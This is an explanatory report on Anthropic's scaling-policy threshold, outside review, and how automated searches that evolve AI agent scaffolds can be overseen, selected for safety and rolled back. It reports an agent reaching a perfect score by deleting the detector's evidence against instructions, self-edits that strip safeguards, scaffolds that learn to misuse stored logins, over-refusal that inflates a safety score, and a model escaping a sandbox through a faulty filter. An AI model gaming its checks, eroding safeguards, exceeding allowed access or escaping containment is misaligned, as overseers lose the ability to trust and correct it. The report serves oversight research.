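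The threshold was vague enough to give Anthropic a good deal of freedom. On the same evidence, it could have waited for a measured doubling, argued that the baseline was too slow, or pointed to the share of progress that did not come from AI. Anthropic deserves some credit for choosing the more cautious answer. But investors can sue over risks that a prospectus leaves out, so it also had a legal reason to be cautious that it would not have had in an ordinary product launch.

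Declaring the threshold met also required fairly little of Anthropic, which did not have to stop training or withdraw a model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits at this threshold to pursue goals in its safety roadmap. These include ambitious security research, systematic tests of how its models behave and an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats. Anthropic describes roadmap goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, and it had already launched the security projects by April.

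Little of this is human review. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents in August flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. More logging would give the software more to search but would not necessarily increase the number of transcripts people read.

### When outsiders must review the evidence

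The policy does require one review by people outside the company, whenever a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the responsible scaling officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that helps choose the board) can decide whether a report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object if that decision is wrong.

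The first condition may still not be met. Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its overall pace, but the review clause depends on a conclusion about a particular model, and Anthropic has said that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the threshold. Read literally, the policy allows the company to reach its threshold without having any model that requires outside review.

The second condition also has a gap. It covers redactions, but a company can omit evidence from the report or summarise it in a sentence. METR found that the February report depended heavily on such evidence and had no specific redactions to assess. A stricter clause would cover any evidence readers can't check, whatever the reason.

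If both conditions are met, Anthropic chooses the reviewers in consultation with its board and with the approval of the Trust. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. At least one reviewer must see every section of the report, with only legally required redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and recommend ways to reduce the risk.

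The outside reviewers can't stop development or release. This is the weak form of review, and by default it comes after the decision. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on the risk assessment and on any plans for development or release, then pass the report to the board and the Trust. Anthropic has a further week to send it to the outside reviewers. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks. Anthropic hopes to have outside reviews finished before the board considers a report, and may require this later.

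Outside reviewers already have more access than the clause guarantees. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing a different chapter of the August report, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. That arrangement would not satisfy the compulsory clause, which lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential.

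There is no public evidence that a compulsory review has begun. METR's November review was voluntary, because Anthropic did not consider the models in the August report to be past the threshold. Zinner, writing on 12 November, found no announcement of the crossing on Anthropic's news or policy pages, and the company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was also considering a change to the policy to keep people in control of how it develops frontier models. Anthropic does not currently expect that Claude could safely design its successors without meaningful human oversight.

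The Trust could ask for an outside review at any time. Otherwise, the next one could come with the next risk report, due by mid-February 2027. If that report meets both conditions, the reviewers' comments would probably arrive in March, four months after Anthropic declared the threshold met. At twice the old rate of progress, its models would have improved as much in those four months as they once did in eight.

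## How does automated search create agents that nobody has reviewed?

Anthropic and its reviewers spent much of 2026 working out whether a handful of models had crossed one threshold. An automated search can produce several new agents in a day, and each one raises the same question. Three published systems show how this works. All three change only the scaffold and keep the underlying model fixed, and each automates more of the work than the one before.

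### Meta Agent Search

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, gave the job of designing agents to another agent, which they called the meta agent. Their search keeps an archive, the stored set of earlier candidates, and starts it with well-known designs that people made by hand. One of these asks the model to reason step by step before it answers, and another has several copies of a model debate. Each round then goes as follows:

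1. The meta agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes it as code.
2. It goes over the design twice to make sure it is new.
3. The program tests the new agent on practice questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent has up to five attempts to repair it.
4. The program adds the agent and its score to the archive.

GPT-4 designed the agents, which ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. After 30 rounds, the best new agent scored 53.4% on a set of maths questions, against 39.0% for the best hand-made design. In reading comprehension the score rose from 65.8 to 79.4 out of 100, but in science the three-point gain was within the margin of error. The improvement in maths carried over to a benchmark the search had never used, where the best new agent scored 69.5% and the best hand-made one 43.6%.

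The meta agent never changed, and Hu and colleagues ran all the generated code in isolated containers and inspected it by hand. That was practical with 25 or 30 agents per run.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had coding agents rewrite themselves instead of using a separate designer. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and then tests it.

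The search starts from one simple agent, which is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each round:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the records of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes its child.
4. The program tests the child on 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more.
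5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score.

About half of the children passed that last test. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best hand-built open-source agent scored 51% on a comparable set of SWE-bench tasks. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 per new agent.

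The rule for picking parents matters for oversight. The program gives each agent a weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its working children. The chance of being picked is proportional to w. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine children has a weight of 0.050. An agent that solves only 20% and has no children has a weight of 0.047, so it is almost as likely to be the next parent.

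This works better than always building on the leading agent, an approach that reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench. The best agent's lineage includes two agents that scored lower than their parents. A low score therefore doesn't remove an agent from the search, and an agent too weak to cross any review threshold may soon be the ancestor of the strongest one.

### A perfect score with the fault still there

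Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up the results of a tool it hadn't used, so Zhang and colleagues also ran 150 rounds of the search to find an agent that didn't do this. They scored the candidates with an automatic detector and hid its code from the agents.

One descendant reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage. It had removed the record the detector relied on, against explicit instructions, and the original fault remained. Among agents that made real progress, the highest score was 1.67.

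Hiding the detector's code from the agents made this kind of reward hacking less common, but the detector still depended on evidence that the agents produced, and they could change how they produced it. A capability check in this kind of search needs to collect its own evidence, for example by recording tool use from outside the agent's code. Somebody also has to read the code changes, because here the score alone looked like complete success.

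### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that rewriting an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. Getting better at judging research papers doesn't help an agent improve itself in this way. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, addresses this by making the improvement procedure editable too.

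A hyperagent is a program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code. Both start out very simple, and the meta agent's initial instruction is little more than to modify any part of the code. The search picks parents much as before, but the meta agent can also read the whole archive of earlier agents and their results.

In one experiment, the search worked on two tasks at once for 100 rounds. The first task was to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. Accuracy on unseen papers rose from zero to 71%, compared with 63% for a published hand-made reviewer. The zero exaggerates the gain because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. The second task was to write the reward that trains a simulated four-legged robot, and the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. A run like this used about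 84 million tokens, 33 million to rewrite agents and the rest to test them. In a separate coding experiment, the score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's result.

The most important result for a safety rule came when Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from those two jobs to a third, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. The transferred agents scored zero at first. After 50 rounds, with the meta agent now held fixed, their best descendants reached 63%. The original, unevolved agent still scored zero after the same 50 rounds.

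Transferring only the meta agent produced a gain of 62 points, almost the whole benefit, while transferring only the task agent produced a gain of 10. The skill that carried over was making better agents. Without being told to, the hyperagents had written themselves tools to track their scores and keep notes on what had worked.

These are small experiments on fixed sets of tasks, and progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. The team doesn't claim to have shown accelerating improvement, but it warns that such systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret", and that sandboxes and controlled tests may become inadequate as the systems become more capable.

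None of the experiments ran that fast. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced fewer than six agents a day, so one person could have read every change. Much of the limit was the cost of testing. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench, but only $5 on Polyglot with a cheaper model. At $5 each, the software company from the earlier example could test its 2,000 candidates for $10,000 a day, and a shortage of reviewers would limit it long before the cost did.

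### The parts that agents could not edit

In the main Hyperagents experiments, the agents could rewrite their prompts, tools, memory and control logic, but several things stayed out of their reach. Three of these are good places for an outside check:

- **The underlying model.** Whoever supplies it can test it separately, replace it or cut off access.
- **The evaluation.** Every candidate has to go through it, so a developer can add a test for a dangerous ability alongside the ordinary tasks.
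- **The choice of parents.** Setting an agent's weight to zero prevents it from having children while a person examines it.

The number of rounds was also fixed, so the developer has a natural stopping point. A check inside an agent's own code would be much weaker, because the next rewrite could remove it. In their work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues had already suggested exploring a part of the system that agents can't modify and that could evaluate and halt the rest.

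Developers choose where to put this boundary. Hyperagents reports a side experiment in which the newest agent could rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The average score was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the human-written rule, and the differences were within the noise. On that evidence, a developer loses nothing by keeping the rule fixed. But Hyperagents describes editable selection and evaluation as promising future work, and a developer who tries it would give the agents control of the places where a check could go. That change deserves its own human review, whatever the agents score at the time.

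### Why one test before release fits badly

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that current safety frameworks in general, like Google's, schedule new assessments around training. But none of these three systems trains its underlying model.

If a company had set a review threshold at 40% on SWE-bench and tested the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent, it would have measured 20% and let the run go ahead. Two weeks later, that agent's best descendant scored 50%.

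Replacing the model can raise the score further. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19% in the original scaffold and 59.5% when the team put it into the best evolved one. A company that tested only the new model in its old scaffold and its old model in the new scaffold would have seen 19% and about 50%, and might have concluded that no agent it could build from them would score higher than about 50%.

The maths-grading result is even harder to catch with a one-off test. A transferred hyperagent and an unevolved one both scored zero at first, and the difference between them appeared only after they had run for a while. Testing for it means giving an agent several rounds on an unfamiliar job and measuring how much its descendants improve, which is slower and more expensive than asking it questions.

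Rejecting an agent doesn't get rid of its code. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes a newer search in the same family, warns that a mistaken or malicious self-edit can persist in an agent's descendants.

Automated search can also remove safeguards. *Masked Erosion* (2026) studies the step at which these systems accept or reject a change. If the current model would behave safely without a written safety rule, deleting the rule doesn't affect the test results, so the search may accept the deletion even though a later model might need the rule. The paper also cites work showing that changes that are safe individually can be unsafe together, so a reviewer who sees only the latest change may approve each step towards a bad result. The next section covers methods that try to address these problems by building safety into the selection step.

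### Checking every candidate, the best ones or the trend

A developer can run a capability check on every candidate, on the top candidates in each round, or on the progress of the search as a whole.

Checking every candidate is the most thorough option, and the best time to do it is after the ordinary test and before the candidate joins the archive. The Darwin Gödel Machine already does something similar when it discards child agents that can't edit code. A check at this point also covers weak agents that may later become important ancestors. But it has to use little compute, so it will miss things. The candidate will also have run before the check, because an agent can't be scored without running it. The sandbox therefore has to contain an agent of unknown ability, and OpenAI's accident in September showed that a model can get out through a faulty network filter.

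Checking only the highest-scoring agents leaves more money for better tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives its longest SWE-bench test, of 200 tasks, only to agents that solve more than 40% of the first 60 and rank among the top two. This approach can miss an agent that is mediocre at fixing software but good at something dangerous, such as getting around its monitoring.

Luck is another problem when there are many candidates. Suppose that all 2,000 of a day's candidates would solve 40% of tasks in the long run, and that each takes a 60-task test. The standard deviation of one score is

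√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) ≈ 6.3 percentage points.

The highest of 2,000 such scores will typically be about 3.4 standard deviations above the average, or roughly 62%. A threshold at 55% would therefore trigger human review every day even if no candidate had improved. The remedy is to retest the apparent winners on fresh tasks before involving a person, which takes little extra work because there are few of them.

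The rate of improvement is the easiest thing to watch, since the search already produces the scores. It suits a threshold based on pace, like Anthropic's, but would miss a slow search that found one dangerous skill. If a search that had levelled off starts improving again, the agents may have found a way to change something new, and people should pause the search to find out what. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* argues that self-revision levels off as long as the set of changes an agent can reach stays the same, and can keep accelerating only if that set grows.

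These checks work best together: a low-compute automatic test for every candidate, a second test for the top candidates, and a limit on the search's pace that pauses the whole search when exceeded. A developer who can use only one should choose the first, because the other two don't examine most of the agents that later generations may descend from.

### Stopping the search and rolling it back

Stopping the search is simple if the controls are outside the agents' code. The developer starts no new rounds, ends any tests still running and makes the archive read-only, so that reviewers can see what each agent changed.

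Going back to an earlier state takes more care. Ren and colleagues note that scaffold changes are usually easier to reverse than model changes, and they trace the idea of undoing self-modifications to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber and others in the 1990s. Those systems undid changes that had not led to faster rewards. A safety reviewer, however, may have to undo a change that worked extremely well and that the search would otherwise keep.

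How much the developer has to discard depends on what each new agent could draw on:

| System | What a new agent draws on | What to discard with a rejected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | The whole archive | Every agent designed after it joined the archive |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its parent's code and test records | All of its descendants |
| Hyperagents | Its parent's code, and anything it reads in the archive | Its descendants, and any later agent that may have copied from it |

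The approach in the first row can be expensive. In one Meta Agent Search run on visual puzzles, the best agent combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored well when they first appeared. Losses can also be large when agents form a family tree. Agent 24 in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive led to a burst of later improvements, so rejecting it near the end would have thrown away much of the run. At $275 an agent, discarding 40 agents wastes $11,000 and about a week's work.

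A developer may be able to remove a rejected feature and keep the rest of the agent. The team used a method that could do this when it tested which part of a hyperagent carried the benefit to a new job. It treated each line of descent as a chain of code changes and removed every change to one part. Nobody would have tested the resulting agent, so it would have to be evaluated again. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) does not assume that all such systems carry changes forward by the same rule, so a rollback plan for one may leave something behind in another. Rollback also cannot retrieve data that has already left the sandbox.

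### Whether any system hands over to people

None of these three systems pauses for human review when it reaches a defined level of capability. Hu and colleagues did inspect the code, and the other two teams kept full records and monitored the experiments. But the Darwin Gödel Machine evaluates its own changes "without any human intervention" and would not have waited for approval at any score.

Two newer systems use other triggers for review. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that develops itself. Changes to its core go through a review step, and an operator can halt, replace or roll back the agent. Switching it to a different underlying model requires an audit, partly because a new model could make it more capable. These reviews depend on the kind of change, so nobody has to measure the agent's ability first. *Mendel Gödel Machine* bases its trigger on access, calling for a fresh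 review before anyone uses its agents outside the sandbox. Its developers did no dedicated safety audit of the agents the search produced.

There seems to be no clear published example of a search that refers a candidate to people for review when it reaches a stated capability. This step would be easy to add, because the program already scores every candidate and uses the scores to choose parents. It could give any candidate above a certain score a weight of zero in that choice until a named person approves it. Choosing the score is harder, because a candidate can reach it by luck or by interfering with the test, and a dangerous candidate can stay below it.

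## How can safety criteria be built into the search?

An evolutionary search decides which candidates to keep by scoring them with a fitness function. If that function counts only finished tasks, an agent that frees disk space by deleting a colleague's files scores as well as one that frees it properly. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) suggests adding safety tests to the tests each agent already takes. The developer then has to decide how much a bad safety result should count against a good task score.

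Suppose a search has produced four agents, and the developer wants unsafe actions in no more than 1% of trials. Three selection rules treat the agents as follows:

| Agent | Task score | Unsafe actions | Score with a penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 5 | Within the 1% limit? | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 8% | **74** | 66 | 42 | No | Yes |
| B | 74 | 2% | 72 | **70** | 64 | No | Yes |
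| C | 70 | 0.5% | 69.5 | 69 | **67.5** | Yes | Yes |
| D | 60 | 0% | 60 | 60 | 60 | Yes | Yes |

### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest rule takes points off for unsafe behaviour:

fitness = task score − λ × unsafe-action rate

The rate is in percentage points, and λ is the penalty for each point. The search selects A when λ is below about 1.3, B when it is between about 1.3 and 2.7, and C when it is between about 2.7 and 20. It selects D, which never does anything unsafe, only when λ is above 20.

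The developer has to set the penalty before knowing what the search will find, and a fixed penalty has less effect as agents improve. With a penalty of 2, an agent that scored 90 with an 8% unsafe rate would beat all four agents, even though it is as unsafe as A, which lost under the same penalty.

Some reasonable compromises can never win. Suppose a fifth agent scores 71 with a 1.5% unsafe rate, which makes it safer than B and more capable than C. It still loses at every penalty, because B beats it at any penalty below 6 and C beats it at any penalty above 1.

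A combined score can still stop a search from sacrificing safety for usefulness, or the reverse. *SHE* (2026), a system that evolves safety scaffolds, accepts a change only if a joint measure of the two improves. In one run it accepted no changes between rounds 5 and 17, although some of the rejected changes improved a single measure.

### Rejecting candidates over a limit

A limit removes the trade altogether. Engineers who use evolutionary search on problems with hard constraints, such as a bridge that must bear a certain load, often compare candidates by three feasibility rules:

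- If both candidates are within the limit, the one with the higher task score wins.
- If only one is within the limit, it wins whatever its task score.
- If both are over the limit, the one that is over by less wins.

In the example, these rules rank C first, then D, B and A. The third rule matters early in a search, when every candidate may be over the limit and the program still needs a direction. A company shouldn't use it to choose which agent to deploy, because the least unsafe of several agents over the limit is still unacceptable. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) similarly separates a candidate's score from the safety evidence it needs before adoption.

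An agent can stay within a safety limit by doing nothing. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) selects among possible repairs to an agent's mistakes. It therefore also sets minimum levels for usefulness, which remove repairs that merely refuse the task. A minimum task score of 65 would remove D.

The developer also has to decide whether the limit covers the agents that run, the agents the search edits next, or both. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* compared these options on small programs that check permissions before acting. Language models optimised the programs for four rounds, and then the experimenters introduced a new way for a permission to lapse. Re-checking only the programs that the search edited left unsafe programs in use at the end of 22 of 72 runs, no better than not re-checking at all. Re-checking only the programs in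 use left no unsafe programs in use on the original tests and two on independently built tests. Re-checking both groups left none on either set of tests.

A company that can apply only one check should therefore apply it to what the search runs. This also suits a search in which weak or flawed agents later prove to be useful ancestors, because they can stay in the archive as long as the sandbox contains them.

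The limit also needs a fallback. In 14 cases in the same study, the running program and both proposed replacements failed their tests. In every case, a rule that kept the running program when it rejected the replacements left an unsafe program running, while going back to the original program, which was still correct, restored safety. If no earlier version passes the current tests, the safe choice is to pause.

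### Keeping every good trade-off

Pareto selection lets the developer put off choosing between performance and safety. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The Pareto front is the set of agents that no other agent dominates, and the search keeps all of them. A, B, C and D are all on the front, because each step down in task score comes with a lower unsafe rate. An agent that scored 68 with a 3% unsafe rate would not be on the front, since B and C both have higher scores and lower unsafe rates.

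In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) used this rule to evolve scaffolds in which several copies of a model can work together. They started from seven hand-designed scaffolds, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ten new ones in each of 20 generations, and ran the scaffolds on the smaller GPT-4o mini. The program grouped similar scaffolds and found the Pareto front within each group, which keeps unusual designs from being eliminated. Claude then altered one scaffold from the fronts or combined two. To measure safety, the researchers gave each scaffold 100 prompts meant to draw out harmful replies and had a language model judge the answers against a written set of principles.

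Rosser and Foerster ran the search three times, with a different capability test each time. On held-out questions, the reading comprehension run gave these results, all out of 100:

| Scaffold | Reading comprehension | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable starting scaffold | 78.0 | 25.8 | 87.2 |
| Safest starting scaffold | 71.4 | 40.8 | 85.2 |
| Most capable evolved scaffold | 79.0 | 46.4 | 88.0 |
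| Safest evolved scaffold | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |

The reported results are an average safety gain of 79.4% and capability that is the same or better. The average combines gains of about 111%, 107% and 21% over the safest starting scaffold, and the smallest is within the margin of error. The capability claim doesn't hold for reading comprehension, where the scaffold with the 111% gain scored 62.0 against 71.4.

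The same run also found a scaffold that was slightly better than every starting scaffold on all three measures. The search kept both this scaffold and the much safer, less capable one, so a person can choose between them. When Rosser and Foerster searched for capability alone, safety improved only modestly.

However, the front keeps A as long as no other agent scores 82, so the search keeps breeding from an agent that is unsafe 8% of the time. With many measures, nearly every agent is unbeaten on some combination of them, so the front rules out few agents. Applying the 1% limit first solves the first problem and leaves only C and D. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) instead requires an agent to be useful enough before it can become a parent. The search then picks parents from the front, allowing for the uncertainty of short tests. Candidates that fail stay on record as counterexamples.

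### Testing each candidate against an adversary

A measured unsafe rate depends on which trials the developer thought to run. An adversary looks for the trials on which an agent does worst. If the adversary could raise C's unsafe rate from 0.5% to 4%, D would be the only agent left within the limit.

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, set this up as a game in which the designer moves first. GPT-5.1 designs a system of several cooperating agents. A second model, Qwen3 32B, takes control of one of those agents and tries to make the system do harm. The designer sees the strongest attacks and revises the system. After 25 designs, with 25 attacks on each, the program selects the system with the highest value of

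q(normal use) + η × s(under attack)

where q is the quality of the work, s is safety and η is the weight on safety, which they set to 1. This is a weighted sum, much like the penalty rule, but the safety score in it comes from the strongest attacks found. Judge models rated both quantities from 1 to 5, and their ratings agreed well with human ratings of 50 sample runs.

The starting systems had common safeguards, such as tool filters and limits on which agent could use which tool. A stronger baseline, Guardian Agents, adds separate agents that intercept messages and abort the task when they detect something harmful.

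| Type of work | Safety under attack: starting system | Safety under attack: MaMa | Targeted attacks that succeed: Guardian Agents | Targeted attacks that succeed: MaMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 1.66 | 3.81 | 52% | 17% |
| Personal assistant | 1.53 | 3.75 | 31% | 15% |
| Financial articles | 2.46 | 4.26 | 6% | 5% |
| Code generation | 3.20 | 4.63 | 45% | 25% |

The work was about as good as when the search optimized for quality alone. Many of the new designs added agents that check the others. Often, one agent must request an action, a second must draft it and a third must approve it. These checks are automated, but they give a human reviewer a clear place to step in.

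MaMa did not show a clear gain in every test. The difference for financial articles in the last two columns is within the noise. Against attacks that arrive through an agent's tools, MaMa did no better in code generation than the best existing defence (9.7% of attacks succeeded, against 7.9%). Most of the designs remained robust when the adversary controlled up to three agents, but safety fell steeply beyond that. A system that has withstood 25 attacks from a mid-sized open model may still fail against a better attacker.

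Testing this way is slow. Testing the 25 travel-planning designs took about two days on two data-centre processors, and testing the personal assistant took four and a half days. The software company with 2,000 candidates a day could test only a few finalists this way.

### How a search wears out its safety test

All four rules become less reliable as the search goes on, partly through luck. Suppose 100 candidates each have a true unsafe rate of 5%, and each gets 50 trials. The probability that one of them shows no fault is

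0.95^50 ≈ 0.077

so about eight of the 100 will look perfectly safe. A 1% limit rejects the other 92, because a single unsafe action in 50 is already 2%, and the search builds on the lucky eight. With 2,000 such candidates a day, about 154 would pass.

More trials help. For a single agent, about 300 trials without a fault are enough to rule out an unsafe rate above 1%. With 2,000 candidates that are all just over the limit, keeping the chance that any of them slips through to 5% means solving

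0.99^n = 0.05 / 2,000

which gives n ≈ 1,055. Two thousand times as many candidates need only three and a half times as many trials each. The trouble is what this does to good agents. C, with its true rate of 0.5%, would get through 300 trials without a fault only 22% of the time, and through 1,055 about one time in 200. The company would have to allow a few faults in a longer test, which costs more still.

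Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, offer a less wasteful way to make the acceptance standard stricter. Their method, TRUST, starts with a limit on the share of accepted changes that may be harmful, and spreads that limit over the whole search by giving each round an error allowance, α. The program accepts a change once the measure of evidence for it reaches 1/α. For a harmful change, that measure averages no more than 1, so if α is 0.05, it reaches the required 20 at most one time in 20. Each accepted change makes later allowances larger, because one mistake is then a smaller share of all accepted changes. TRUST also requires more evidence when earlier rounds have already used the test tasks.

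Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with the common rule of accepting any change that scores higher. Over 30 rounds, with three benchmarks and two models, an average of 45.6% of the changes accepted under the common rule were not improvements, compared with 2.8% under TRUST. TRUST's final agents were also slightly better on average. But TRUST accepted only about 14% of the real improvements, while the common rule accepted about half. Two stricter methods, which try to prevent even one bad acceptance, accepted three changes in total.

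These figures measure task performance. TRUST was set to tolerate a loss of up to 10 percentage points per change, which would be far too loose to enforce a 1% limit on unsafe actions. Its guarantee also depends on an assumption about how much bias comes from reusing test tasks, and Gao and colleagues have no method for setting that figure from data.

Requiring a statistically significant improvement protects safeguards only from deletions that score higher by luck. *Masked Erosion* ran 411 improvement loops on agents with four overlapping written safeguards. Most loops proposed deleting one safeguard per round and recorded whether the selection rule allowed it. When the safeguards had little effect on the task, a rule that accepted any higher score left the agent unprotected in five of six loops, while a significance test did so in none.

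But some safeguards slowed the agent down, so deleting them raised the task score, and the deletions often passed the significance test. Using more tasks per round made this worse. With one safeguard's performance penalty held constant, all six loops stayed protected at 20 tasks per round and all six lost protection at 40, because the gain from removing the safeguard was detectable in the larger test.

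### When the criterion is wrong

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, proved that faster search doesn't help when the evaluator rewards the wrong thing. In their model an agent chooses between two actions and picks the first with probability f. The best value of f in the real environment is p, but the evaluator rewards closeness to a different value, p̃. In each generation the agent produces n random variants, the evaluator keeps the one closest to p̃, and learning then closes part of the remaining distance:

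new distance to p̃ = (1 − λ)(1 − ρU) × old distance

Here λ is the share of the distance that learning closes, ρ is the largest share that any one variant can close, and U is the largest of n random draws between 0 and 1. More variants make U larger on average, so the agent approaches p̃ faster. With λ at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, one variant per generation closes about a third of the distance and ten close about half. The agent's score keeps improving, but its real shortfall settles above zero, at the loss from behaving as p̃ when p is right. More search does not remove this loss.

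Lo and Zhao measure the real shortfall as

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose the agent starts at f = 0.4, the best value is 0.6 and the evaluator rewards 0.7. The shortfall is 0.081 at the start, falls to about zero as f passes 0.6, and rises again to 0.023 at 0.7. Someone watching only the score would see progress throughout. If the evaluator rewarded 0.85, the agent would end with a shortfall of 0.183, more than twice what it started with. A real search satisfied a flawed criterion when the Darwin Gödel Machine agent reached a perfect score by removing the detector's evidence.

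The theorem doesn't mean that every imperfect test is harmful. For small errors, the shortfall grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. The model also allows recovery, because agents that already behave correctly do better in the real environment and eventually outnumber the rest. But if they began as one in 10,000, catching up with an evaluator that rewards 0.7 would take about 400 generations. Checking real outcomes directly would reveal the problem much sooner.

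### When an agent can become almost anything

Even a sound criterion is no use if good test results don't carry over to new cases. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) proved that a self-modifying agent keeps the standard guarantee that they will if and only if everything the agent's own policy could turn it into, taken together, has a bounded VC dimension. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of a family of rules by the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way.

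Their example is a learner that separates points on a line with a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can produce any pattern of labels on d + 1 points. If the learner raises the degree without limit whenever that improves its results, it can eventually fit any finite set of examples perfectly, errors included, and a perfect fit is then no evidence that it will label the next case correctly. A coding agent that keeps adding templates, tools and memory until the visible tests pass may be overfitting those tests in much the same way.

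Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it meets two conditions. The error on separate test data must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for sampling error and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. The changed agent must also stay within a family of limited flexibility that the developer fixed in advance. If the first agent is wrong 20% of the time, the best agent in the family 10% of the time, and τ is one percentage point, at most ten changes can ever be accepted.

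An agent that loses the guarantee may still perform well. The guarantee covers the worst possible data, and large neural networks often do well on new cases without a useful guarantee of this kind. The gates are also very demanding. Ignoring constants, a family with a VC dimension of 100 and 10,000 test cases gives an ε of about 0.1, so a change would have to cut the error by more than 20 percentage points to pass. It is also unclear how a company would calculate the VC dimension of an agent that can write its own code. The result is still a reason for developers to limit what the search may change, as well as test what it produces.

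### Fresh tests and a locked evaluator

Retesting the apparent winners on fresh tasks, as suggested in the last section, also helps when a safety test has been overused. The search itself should never use these tasks. Every result reveals something about them, so the retest should return only a pass or a fail, and the developer should replace the tasks regularly. The bar for passing should rise with the number of candidates tested, including those that failed.

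Stored scores can also become outdated when the rules change. In another part of *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, the search used stored scores to choose programs from an archive. After the permission rules changed, it kept an unsafe program in 22 of 48 runs, although every affected archive contained a correct one. Re-scoring the archive under the new rules reduced this to zero on the original tests. Independently built tests still found unsafe programs in three runs, so having someone else write some of the tests is worthwhile.

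Like the other checks in the last section, the evaluator belongs outside the code that agents can edit. The guarantee from Wang and colleagues' two gates holds only if the agent can't weaken them, and an agent that gains from passing the gates may have a reason to weaken them. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) keeps all its safeguards in parts the agent can't modify. These safeguards include isolated sandboxes, a check that accepts only edits to the scaffold, and a scan of test runs for reward hacking.

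The search can also protect written safeguards from edits. In four of the loops in *Masked Erosion*, a language model could rewrite the agent's scaffold freely, but the program restored the safety text after each edit. The final agents did no harm when they ran on the model used in the search, but they misused someone else's login details in 1.9% of runs on a weaker model.

Another method is to remove each safeguard in turn and accept a change only if the agent stays safe whichever one is missing. In a set of loops that planted deletions, this cut misuse under the weaker model to 4%, from 48% when any change that raised the score was accepted. Where safeguards slowed the work, it lowered task success by 35 percentage points, while locking only the most important safeguard lowered it by 5.

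### What should still go to a person

Automated tests catch only the faults that someone has thought to describe. One of Rosser and Foerster's evolved scaffolds scored 95.2% for safety, far above the rest, but it refused questions outside its field and scored only 49.6 for helpfulness. A helpfulness test now catches this, but only because people recognised that refusing questions could raise a safety score.

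Locking the safety text leaves a similar gap. One agent in *Masked Erosion* gained a tip, outside the locked text, against "extra profile/account checks". In three runs of GEPA, a widely available prompt optimiser, every rule about login details survived word for word, but two of the final scaffolds also gained an instruction to log in with whatever details were stored. This did no harm with the original model, but with a weaker one those two scaffolds misused login details in 7 of 80 runs, compared with none of 80 for the starting scaffold.

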